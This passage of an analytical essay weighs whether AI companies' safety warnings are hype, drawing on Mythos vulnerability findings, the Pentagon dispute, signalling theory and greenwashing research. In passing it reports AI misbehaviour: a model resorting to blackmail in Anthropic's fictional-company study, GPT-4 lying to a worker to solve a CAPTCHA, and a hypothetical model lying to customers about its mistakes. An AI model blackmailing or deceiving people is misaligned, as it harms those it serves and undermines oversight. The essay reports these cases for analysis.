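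Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* reported that Anthropic had extrapolated that number from 198 of the model's reports, which its contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90 per cent of cases. The article also noted that some of the findings were less frightening than they sounded. Anthropic said that a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg was not critical and would be hard to exploit. In a test on more than 7,000 open-source projects, Mythos found ways to crash about 600 but only ten severe flaws.

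Leaving out the false-positive rate was a serious omission, but the sample was large enough. If the 198 reports were selected at random, the margin of error on a 90 per cent result is only about four percentage points, even if the model produced many thousands of reports. How Anthropic chose the 198 matters more, as does whether the contractors it paid would have judged them more strictly if they had worked for someone else.

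### What outsiders found

Outsiders have since answered part of that second question. Anthropic had the model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms assessed 1,752 of them, according to an account of Anthropic's update on longform.social. The firms found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical.

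Those figures give both sides some support. Fewer than one report in ten was a false alarm, which is good for an automated search. But more than a third of the flaws Mythos rated serious were less serious or not real, so Tom's Hardware was right to distrust the severity ratings. If the remaining reports are like those the firms checked, there are nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total, and "thousands" was accurate. Anthropic published the less flattering percentage itself, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply trying to impress people.

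The companies that used Mythos on their own software also confirmed many of its findings. Anthropic said that after a month its partners had together found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. Mozilla patched 271 flaws that the model had found in Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Mozilla's programmers had no reason to spend time fixing flaws that weren't real, so results like this are easier to trust than Anthropic's total.

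Most of the other flaws have been slower to reach anyone who could fix them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Five months into the project, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, and counted 202 fixes. Anthropic attributes the delay to the time people need to check each report. That is a reasonable explanation, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

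Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos could carry out attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Both could be right, because finding flaws and using them in attacks are different abilities, and Anthropic was most concerned about what the model could do with a flaw once it had found one.

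The institute's first tests, in April, also showed that Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, a limit that Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* emphasised. A month later, a newer version completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By the end of May, the April limits were therefore out of date as evidence of hype.

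### The release in June

Anthropic said in April that it was waiting for safeguards, and Fable 5 had them when it was released to the public in June. The company described the safeguards against hacking as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Gary Marcus thought the release showed that the alarm had been overblown. The release would support that view if Anthropic had dropped its restrictions without explanation, or if people had used Fable 5 freely for hacking and nothing had happened.

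The safeguards made Anthropic's claims harder to check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers found that Fable 5 refused some questions or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the weaker model took over every time. Anthropic then pulled its latest models from circulation, after the American government had placed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The government lifted the controls once the company added more safeguards. At about the same time, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype".

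The warnings were good for business. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a page about cyber defence, Anthropic tells potential customers that Mythos is the first model to break consistently through the protections of modern browsers and operating systems, and that defences built for last year's threats are already behind. A warning used to sell a product may still be accurate.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

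Whether AI would lead to a wave of attacks is a separate question from whether Mythos could find and exploit flaws. Before Anthropic announced the model, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that up to 2027, AI would very probably increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than by creating new kinds of attack. Any later rise that fits this forecast can be explained without Mythos.

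In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the Linux project had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation.

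Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were using software designed to test network security, together with "cheap, capable open models" or access that resellers had obtained illegally. These tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, that the activity was easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

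Sceptics can fairly say that Anthropic emphasised a different danger, which was that Mythos could find unknown flaws and build attacks on them. The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly got in through forgotten keys and other old mistakes, and they seem to have relied mainly on other developers' models. The rise in attacks is therefore good evidence for the general warning that AI would help hackers, but poor evidence about Mythos.

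Withholding Mythos was still useful because it gave Mozilla and others a chance to fix some flaws first. If Anthropic had released the model in April without safeguards, attackers might have been using unknown flaws by the summer, or might have found forgotten keys more easily, though there is no way to know. The NCSC's warnings have since become stronger. On December 1 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaw.

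| Warning | Accusation | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam (2019) | OpenAI wanted publicity | OpenAI found no successful misuse, even after the full release | Wrong about this model, but probably sincere |
| GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA (2023) | OpenAI made the model sound scarier than it was | The researchers supplied the plan, the false name and reminders, but not the lie | Misleading, for unknown reasons |
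| Mythos could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software (2026) | Anthropic inflated the numbers to sell its products | Outside firms confirmed over 1,000 serious flaws but rejected many severity ratings, and British tests found a step up in hacking ability | Mostly right about ability, unproven about the harm avoided, good advertising and probably sincere |
| AI in general would help attackers (2025 and 2026) | Warnings of this kind were hype | Attacks rose from September 2026, mostly through old weaknesses | Right, and the NCSC had nothing to sell |

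### The cost of crying wolf

Cynics are right that false alarms can do harm, and the best-known evidence comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

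The likely explanation is that people who have taken shelter for nothing are slower to do so the next time, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe anyone's decision to take shelter. A later study casts some doubt on this explanation. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the American southeast and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they would protect themselves.

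People who trust a warning less after false alarms are behaving sensibly. Suppose that one new AI model in ten is dangerous and that a company always warns about the dangerous ones. If it also warns about one in ten of the harmless models, a model it warns about has about a 53 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it warns about half of the harmless models, that chance falls to about 18 per cent, so its warnings deserve much less trust, even if it believes every one. But 18 per cent is still nearly twice the 10 per cent chance before the warning, and is more than enough to justify testing the model.

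OpenAI's alarm over GPT-2 seems to have done this kind of harm. Seven years later, Tom's Hardware cited it as a reason to doubt Anthropic. So did Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, who sees both announcements as a new form of an old sales tactic. In the 1970s, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl accused IBM's sales staff of spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about his company's machines. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now spread fear about their own machines so that people will trust only them to keep the public safe. He adds that people should see such announcements only as attempts to manufacture trust. That view doesn't account for cases like Mozilla's, where the warning led to 271 repairs.

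Jones makes the same complaint about lost trust, but he counts failed promises rather than failed warnings. His examples include Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. Those are good reasons to doubt technology executives when they promise benefits. But they are weak evidence of how often the same people are wrong about dangers, which a listener needs to know to judge their warnings.

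That rate is hard to measure for AI. A tornado warning covers a specific place and expires within hours, so forecasters can count their mistakes. OpenAI warned of particular misuses in 2019, so researchers could look for them, and they didn't find them. Amodei warned in September 2026 that models might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. That warning also has a deadline, but because he said "might", it will be hard to say in September 2027 that he was wrong.

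## What indiscriminate suspicion does to costly signals

People who no longer believe a company's warnings can still learn from the sacrifices it makes. But a company that wants to be trusted will keep making sacrifices only as long as it expects observers to draw the right conclusion from them.

### Why a signal has to cost insincere people more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can pick out productive workers when every applicant claims to be one. His answer was education, which can reveal who is productive as long as productive people find it easier. To make the point starkly, he assumed that schooling teaches nothing useful for the job.

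In Spence's example, one group of workers produces goods worth 1 and another produces goods worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1, in effort and money, and the second group half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise their pay by 1, so they don't get the education. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. Employers then find that their educated workers are the more productive ones, and keep the rule. If they required less than 1 unit, everyone would study and employers couldn't use education to distinguish the two groups. If they required more than 2, nobody would study.

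An act can be expensive without being informative. A $10 million donation to safety research costs every company the same amount, so it may show only that the donor has the money to spare. An outside audit is more revealing, because a company with something to hide stands to lose much more from it. A delayed launch can also be revealing, because a company that really fears its model has more reason to accept the lost sales than one that doesn't.

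### A company deciding whether to pay

Suppose that 40 per cent of AI companies are sincere about safety, and that 60 per cent of the sincere ones admit outside auditors, but only 10 per cent of the insincere ones do. Out of 100 companies, 24 sincere ones and six insincere ones admit auditors. An observer who knows these rates should be 80 per cent confident that a company with auditors is sincere (24 out of 30). Of the 70 companies without auditors, 16 are sincere, so the observer should be 23 per cent confident that any one of them is sincere.

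A more cynical observer assumes that half of the insincere companies would admit auditors for appearances' sake. He therefore expects 30 insincere companies among those that admit auditors, and puts the chance that such a company is sincere at only 44 per cent (24 out of 54), compared with 35 per cent (16 out of 46) for a company that doesn't admit them.

Suppose full trust is worth 10 to a company, partial trust is worth proportionately less, and the step costs a sincere company 3. With the first observer, the step raises trust by 57 percentage points, which is worth 5.7. With the second, it raises trust by less than 10 points, which is worth about 1.0. That is less than the step costs, so a company that takes it to earn trust will stop taking it.

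| Share of insincere companies that observers think would take the step | Confidence after the step | Confidence without it | Value of the extra trust | Value minus the cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 23% | 5.7 | +2.7 |
| 30% | 57% | 28% | 3.0 | About 0 |
| 50% | 44% | 35% | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 0 | −3.0 |

The last row shows reflexive cynicism. An observer who thinks insincere companies are as likely as sincere ones to take the step learns nothing from it, and gives a company no reason to sacrifice anything to take it.

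The cynic's mistake can also produce evidence that seems to support it. Once companies stop admitting auditors, he can point out that none of them does anything costly for safety. Spence's employers would discover a similar mistake because they see how their workers perform, and they could then change their rule, but people who watch AI companies may never find out which ones were sincere.

A low opinion of AI companies does much less damage. Suppose an observer thinks only 10 per cent of them are sincere, but knows how often each kind takes the step. He then puts the chance that a company is sincere at about 5 per cent if it doesn't take the step and 40 per cent if it does. That difference is worth 3.5 to the company, which still covers the cost. Someone can therefore be very suspicious of the industry without discouraging honest behaviour, as long as he becomes more confident in a company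 when it does something that insincere companies seldom do.

Gullible observers discourage honest behaviour as well. If a press release about responsibility earned a company as much trust as an audit, few companies would pay for the audit. Every missed case of safety-washing makes a good reputation easier to get, which is unfair to competitors that earned theirs through real safety work.

Nobody has measured these rates for real companies, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that companies act only to be trusted. Some people would hold back a dangerous model even if every newspaper called the decision a stunt. An act that impresses nobody on social media may also impress recruits, insurers or a regulator. The example covers only sincerity, and a sincere company may take a costly step that makes nobody safer.

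### Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months at the company. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees there must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become their own. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", Coxon told Mills. He also said he was leaving the industry. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as the announcement by Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in protest.

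If he had wanted only publicity, he could have waited until early November, when he would have had his shares and his warning would have come just before Anthropic's listing. Leaving in September is therefore some evidence that he wanted more than publicity, though it is hard to know how strong, because the value of the shares he gave up isn't public.

He also kept shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Coxon accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly", which counts against the suspicion that he was trying to damage a competitor of a company he partly owned. If governments acted on his warning, his remaining shares would probably lose value too. He later doubted his decision to resign, but that doesn't change what he was willing to give up when he made it.

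Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, examined Coxon's past in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He found that Coxon had been a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021, before working on any frontier model. In 2022, Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic in 2021.

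Goertzel himself says the exact size of the scholarship is online gossip. He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers service in the effective altruism movement, has long advised young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. He concludes that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" whose exit followed the movement's media playbook.

Goertzel also concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", so he is disputing the popular story that Coxon became afraid because of what he was building, rather than Coxon's sincerity. Someone who feared AI before joining the industry might have reached the same conclusion without seeing anything inside it, which makes Coxon's resignation weaker evidence about Anthropic's models. It is still good evidence of what he believes. A better objection to his sincerity is that he spent three years helping to train the models he feared.

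Coxon's exit would still be informative even if he planned it for maximum effect. In Spence's model, everyone who gets a diploma does so to impress employers, and the diploma is informative because it is costly to get. Evidence that a network of activists had arranged the publicity would be a reason to discount their posts, but Coxon would still have lost the shares.

People can also read too much into the resignation. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, but, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out, he did not call it fake. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners. Dario Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The reply may have been sincere,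 but Amodei gave up far less by making it than Coxon did by resigning.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked about $2 million to be free to criticise the company, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He had joined its governance team two years earlier and had lost trust in its leaders. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the money at stake was at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a little afraid of media attention.

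Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After journalists reported on the agreements, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). But Kokotajlo didn't know he would keep the shares when he refused, so his refusal still showed that he was willing to lose them.

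His choice was in one way more revealing than Coxon's. OpenAI was in effect offering him $2 million to stay silent, and a person with no serious criticism to make would have had little reason to refuse. Coxon, by contrast, would have forfeited his shares by leaving in September even if he had said nothing.

The clause also made other people's silence hard to interpret. If former employees risk most of their savings by complaining, a small number of complaints doesn't show that most of them were satisfied. Agreements like this can hide real safety-washing, and the public won't know how many cases it has missed.

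### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Companies can make sacrifices too, and Anthropic made its most expensive known sacrifice in February 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

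On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei announced on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

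The contract itself was worth up to $200 million over two years, which Anthropic could afford to lose, having raised $30 billion that month. The designation was a much bigger threat. Hegseth's order barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic told an appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

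Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it has lost, and investors more than doubled its valuation within about three months. But as with Kokotajlo, what matters is the loss Anthropic could foresee when it refused, and Hegseth had described that loss in advance. He had also told the company that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's response to the same demand therefore set it apart from its competitors, as a signal should, although some of them may have sincerely thought that the law already set the right limits.

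The courts have since disagreed about the designation. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked it in March, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On August 27 she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. An appeals court in Washington heard a separate case about a designation under a different law. It refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13.

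To decide whether the government's stated fear of sabotage was genuine, Lin compared it with the government's conduct. Just before the designation, Hegseth had proposed a measure that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after it, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract and said the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work. "None of that is consistent with a genuine fear", she wrote. People who accuse companies of safety-washing could use the same method to judge whether a company's stated fear of AI is genuine.

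The judges in Washington put more weight on what Anthropic might do. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed. That fear makes sense only if Anthropic means what it says about its limits. A company that objected just for show would have no reason to sabotage its own product. The people who punished Anthropic for its refusal therefore seem to have believed the refusal was sincere.

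Their fear may still have been unfounded. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon installs it, and can't see directly how the Pentagon uses it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in Washington, said at a May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

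### How admirers and cynics read the refusal

Employees of OpenAI and Google had reason to stay quiet because their employers could gain from Anthropic's exclusion, but they filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Retired military officers and former national security officials also asked the appeals court to hear them in support of the company.

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of selfishness. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, made a more serious objection that doesn't depend on motive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of having a crucial supplier reserve control over lawful military uses. Someone can accept that Anthropic is sincere and still think that elected officials should control those uses.

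A commercial cynic could say that Anthropic gave up fairly little for its good reputation. Its terms still allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. The two limits it kept were contract terms it had no technical means of enforcing, and opposing the surveillance of Americans is unlikely to upset American customers. It also withdrew its promise to pause in the same month, so the cynic can say that it was willing to risk losing a customer but not to risk losing the AI race.

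That last point is a good reason not to generalise from the refusal to everything Anthropic does. But the cynical theory doesn't explain the refusal itself well, because a company that only wanted a good name could have found a safer way to get one than risking billions of dollars and making an enemy of the president. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about those two limits, but much weaker evidence that they would stop training a dangerous model.

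A government that retaliates against a company for a costly signal can deter honest signals just as cynics do, by increasing what the company loses rather than reducing what it gains. If the company in the worked example lost 6 instead of 3 by taking the step, the step would no longer be worth taking for the sake of trust, even if observers judged it correctly and rewarded it with 5.7. Lin found that the government's actions had already chilled speech. Companies that accept the larger loss anyway deserve more belief, but the public will see fewer of them.

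### "Decoding Intentions" and the OpenAI board

Assessing other people's signals can also be risky. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, a report on how governments and AI companies can make their intentions believable. Toner was also on OpenAI's board.

The report describes four kinds of costly signal. Someone can tie their hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. They can sink costs by giving up something at the outset that they can't recover, as Coxon did with his shares. They can accept instalment costs, which are ongoing costs they commit to, such as the cost of continuing inspections. Or they can accept reducible costs, which they bear at the outset but may earn back. Research that makes a model easier to understand might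 be an example, if it also makes the model easier to sell.

The report then compared OpenAI with Anthropic. It credited OpenAI with publishing GPT-4's system card, but judged that ChatGPT's release a few months earlier had overshadowed the card by making competitors hurry. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release one until March 2023, after ChatGPT was out. The report treated that delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up early revenue and attention.

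The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. In November the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and she left the board. Toner said in 2024 that after the paper appeared, Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her removed. The dispute also had other causes, and a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust.

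Altman's objection had some merit, because directors have duties to their organisation and can raise objections in private. But Toner's comparison was unusually credible because she was criticising an organisation she helped to run and praising its competitor. If directors learn that they can lose their seats for publishing such comparisons, fewer will publish them. Outsiders, who know less, will then make most of the judgments about which companies are sincere.

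### The cynic's best reply

A cynic can accept Spence's reasoning and reply that a signal's cost should be counted net of what the sender gains from it. Kokotajlo now leads a well-known research group, and Coxon became famous in a day. Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and sell to cautious customers. If a better reputation makes up for the sacrifice, an insincere person might make it too.

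In the worked example, suppose that admitting auditors would cost most insincere companies 7. They won't do it for trust worth 5.7, but they will if a coming share sale doubles that value to 11.4. The cynic's low opinion of the step then becomes accurate. A measure that distinguished sincere companies when they were small may therefore stop doing so when hundreds of billions of dollars depend on looking responsible.

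This is a good reason to expect larger sacrifices from larger companies, or sacrifices that would hurt an insincere company in particular, but a poor reason to ignore sacrifices altogether. A later benefit explains a sacrifice only if it is large enough and whoever made the sacrifice expected it. Kokotajlo had no obvious way to turn an unpopular refusal into $2 million. Anthropic might have expected some customers to admire its stand against the Pentagon, but a cynic who thinks this explains the refusal should estimate how much that admiration was worth.

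The cynic's other good argument is that companies withdraw their commitments. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent confident that a company is sincere when it promises to pause. Suppose also that, under pressure, half of sincere companies and 90 per cent of insincere ones would withdraw such a promise. If the company withdraws it, the observer's confidence in its sincerity should fall to 69 per cent. If the company then makes a similar promise under similar pressure, the observer should give it only about a 38 per cent chance of being kept. The observer can reasonably think the company is probably sincere and still expect it to break the new promise.

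Anthropic's critics are therefore entitled to discount its next promise to stop, even if they think well of its founders. They have less reason to discount its refusal of February 2026, because Anthropic can't take that back and recover the business it lost. Its commitment to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees falls between the two. Keeping that commitment takes continuing staff time and risks embarrassing findings, and the evaluators can tell the public if Anthropic ends their access.

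## What false accusations cost honest people and honest work

Reflexive cynicism gives a company less reason to let auditors in or delay a launch. It may also make honest companies publish less, drive sincere researchers out of the field and lead readers to ignore good work. Someone who dismisses every safety claim may never find out which ones they should have believed. All of these effects are plausible, but hardly anyone has studied them in AI. The best evidence comes from research on polluting companies, on vegetarians, and on people playing games for small sums of money.

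### Why an honest company might say nothing

At the Earth Summit in Johannesburg in 2002, activists held a mock Academy Awards for greenwashing. BP won for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, which promoted the company's investments in renewable energy without mentioning how much effort it still put into looking for oil. Exxon, which had spent years casting doubt on climate change, got less attention from activists. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) suggest in *Greenwash* that activists are angrier with companies that claim to be virtuous and fall short than with those that never make the claim. The MisAnthropic Statement singles out Anthropic on similar grounds.

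Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad news. In their model, a company has two activities, each of which will turn out well or badly. Everyone knows how likely the company is to do well. Its manager may learn each result early, but investors can't tell whether he has. He can publish or withhold a result, but he can't lie about it. An activist may then audit the company, and punishes it if it published good news while hiding bad news.

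In this example, which uses invented numbers, a good result adds 10 to the company's value and a bad one adds nothing. Managers have a 50 per cent chance of learning each result, and this manager has learned of one good result and one bad one. Each activity has an 80 per cent chance of success at a company with a good reputation and a 20 per cent chance at one with a poor reputation. If the activist is watching, hiding bad news costs a company 6 on average. The table shows what each choice is worth, allowing for what sensible investors would conclude from the manager's silence. The pattern is the one Lyon and Maxwell found.

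| What the manager publishes | Good reputation, no activist | Good reputation, activist | Poor reputation, no activist | Poor reputation, activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good result | 16.7 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| Both results | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Nothing | 13.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Both companies greenwash without the activist, and both stop when the activist is watching. The company with the poor reputation publishes both of its results, because investors would assume the worst if it said nothing. The company with the good reputation becomes secretive and publishes neither, because investors will suppose that it has no results yet and will expect good ones.

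The activist in this model punishes only companies that hid something. False accusations would silence more companies. Suppose the manager of another company with a good reputation knows of one good result and hasn't yet learned the other. Investors would value the company at 18 if it published the good result and 12.7 if it didn't. If activists attacked honest companies too, at the same average cost of 6, publishing would leave the company with 12, which is less than the 12.7 it would have by keeping quiet.

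Studies of companies' environmental disclosures disagree. Two found that dirtier companies disclosed more, while a third found that cleaner ones did. Lyon and Maxwell's model is consistent with both findings because it predicts that disclosure neither rises nor falls steadily as environmental performance improves, so neither finding does much to confirm it. Lyon and Maxwell also cite interviews from 2005 with managers in charge of corporate social responsibility, many of whom worried that publicising their work would look self-serving. One said, "We don't want to go out thumping our chests". Such interviews are anecdotal, and a manager may prefer to describe silence as modesty.

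Writers on business call this kind of silence greenhushing. In 2017 Xavier Font and colleagues compared environmental audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites, and found that the websites mentioned only about 30 per cent of what the businesses did. They traced the gap mainly to the owners' beliefs about what customers wanted, such as not being lectured on holiday, rather than to fear of activists.

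Accusations do not seem to have silenced the leading AI companies. Critics were calling extinction warnings a form of advertising in 2023, but three years later Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos. Silence may not protect a company either. Researchers at rival companies attacked xAI for publishing no safety report on Grok 4, and once xAI's adviser said that it had run the tests, a lack of results could no longer explain the missing report.

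California now requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can no longer say nothing. But companies still decide which unusual experiments to run, and they can avoid an embarrassing result by not looking for it.

### Bad news as publicity

In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, the activist never punishes a company for disclosing bad news about itself. AI companies can't count on the same treatment. When Anthropic's researchers reported that an AI model had resorted to blackmail in a scenario set at a fictional company, David Sacks treated the study as publicity. Quanta Magazine said much the same about the failures companies describe in their system cards.

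Critics have some grounds for this reading, since Anthropic's researchers wanted the blackmail exercise to make an impression and OpenAI's CAPTCHA story was misleading. But suppose a researcher discovers that her company's new model lies to customers about its mistakes. If the company publishes the finding, customers may worry, and critics may say it is boasting about how cunning its model is. If it doesn't, probably nobody outside will know. The critics have made it harder for her to persuade her managers to publish.

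This argument rests on incentives. No AI company is known to have suppressed a safety finding for fear of being accused of hype, though one that had would be unlikely to admit it. For now, the clearer harm is to readers, because someone who dismisses the blackmail study as advertising won't ask whether other companies' models behave the same way.

### Why people punish good deeds done for gain

Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million in nine years for charitable causes such as research on AIDS and breast cancer. But it was a business, and Pallotta earned nearly $400,000 a year. When the public found out, the criticism was so severe that the company soon collapsed. Pallotta reported that donations from one annual fundraiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

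In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) tested whether people judge a good deed done for gain more harshly than a selfish act that helps nobody. In the first experiment, some participants read about a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who worked there. Others read the same story set in a coffee shop. The man did a good job in both, but participants rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9 when he helped homeless people and 5.62 when he served coffee. A third group read both stories and rated the two men about equally, so the harsher judgment seems to disappear when people can compare the cases.

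The prejudice also cost money in a hypothetical hiring decision. Participants who imagined running a charity chose between a fundraiser who took a percentage and one who charged a flat $10,000 but often raised less. On average, they would give up about $173,000 of the charity's money before hiring the one who took a percentage. Participants who imagined running a corporation, with the same sums at stake, would give up only about $59,000.

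Newman and Cain think that when a shop owner gives millions to charity for good publicity, people compare him with someone who gives for unselfish reasons, but that when he spends the same millions on advertising, it doesn't occur to them that he could have given the money away. In the third experiment, participants rated the donor at 5.70 and the advertiser at 6.34, a difference that just missed the conventional threshold for significance. Other participants, who were reminded of what the man could have done with the money instead, rated the donor higher, at 6.53 to the advertiser's 5.49.

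The effect was weaker for a real company, the clothing chain Gap, which had promised half the profits from certain products to the fight against HIV and malaria. Participants who read about the campaign and were reminded that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than participants who had read nothing about it, but they considered it no less moral. Reading about the campaign without the reminder improved ratings of Gap's morality, and the reminder removed that improvement.

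The main result held up when the research was repeated. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated two of the experiments with 501 people chosen to resemble the American population, using methods registered in advance. The gap between the donor (5.28) and the advertiser (6.76) was larger than before, and the reminder reversed it again. Participants also rated the donor as more deceptive (5.06 against 3.36).

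That last result suggests that people object more to the pretence than to the profit. In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) proposes that people reserve praise and trust for those who make a sacrifice, and regard anyone who gets them without one as a cheat. He retold the story of the volunteer to 798 Americans. In the original version, the shelter volunteer was again rated lower, at 4.63 against 5.33. In a new version, the man told the woman at his interview that he was there only because he wanted to date her, and the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.07 and 5.09.

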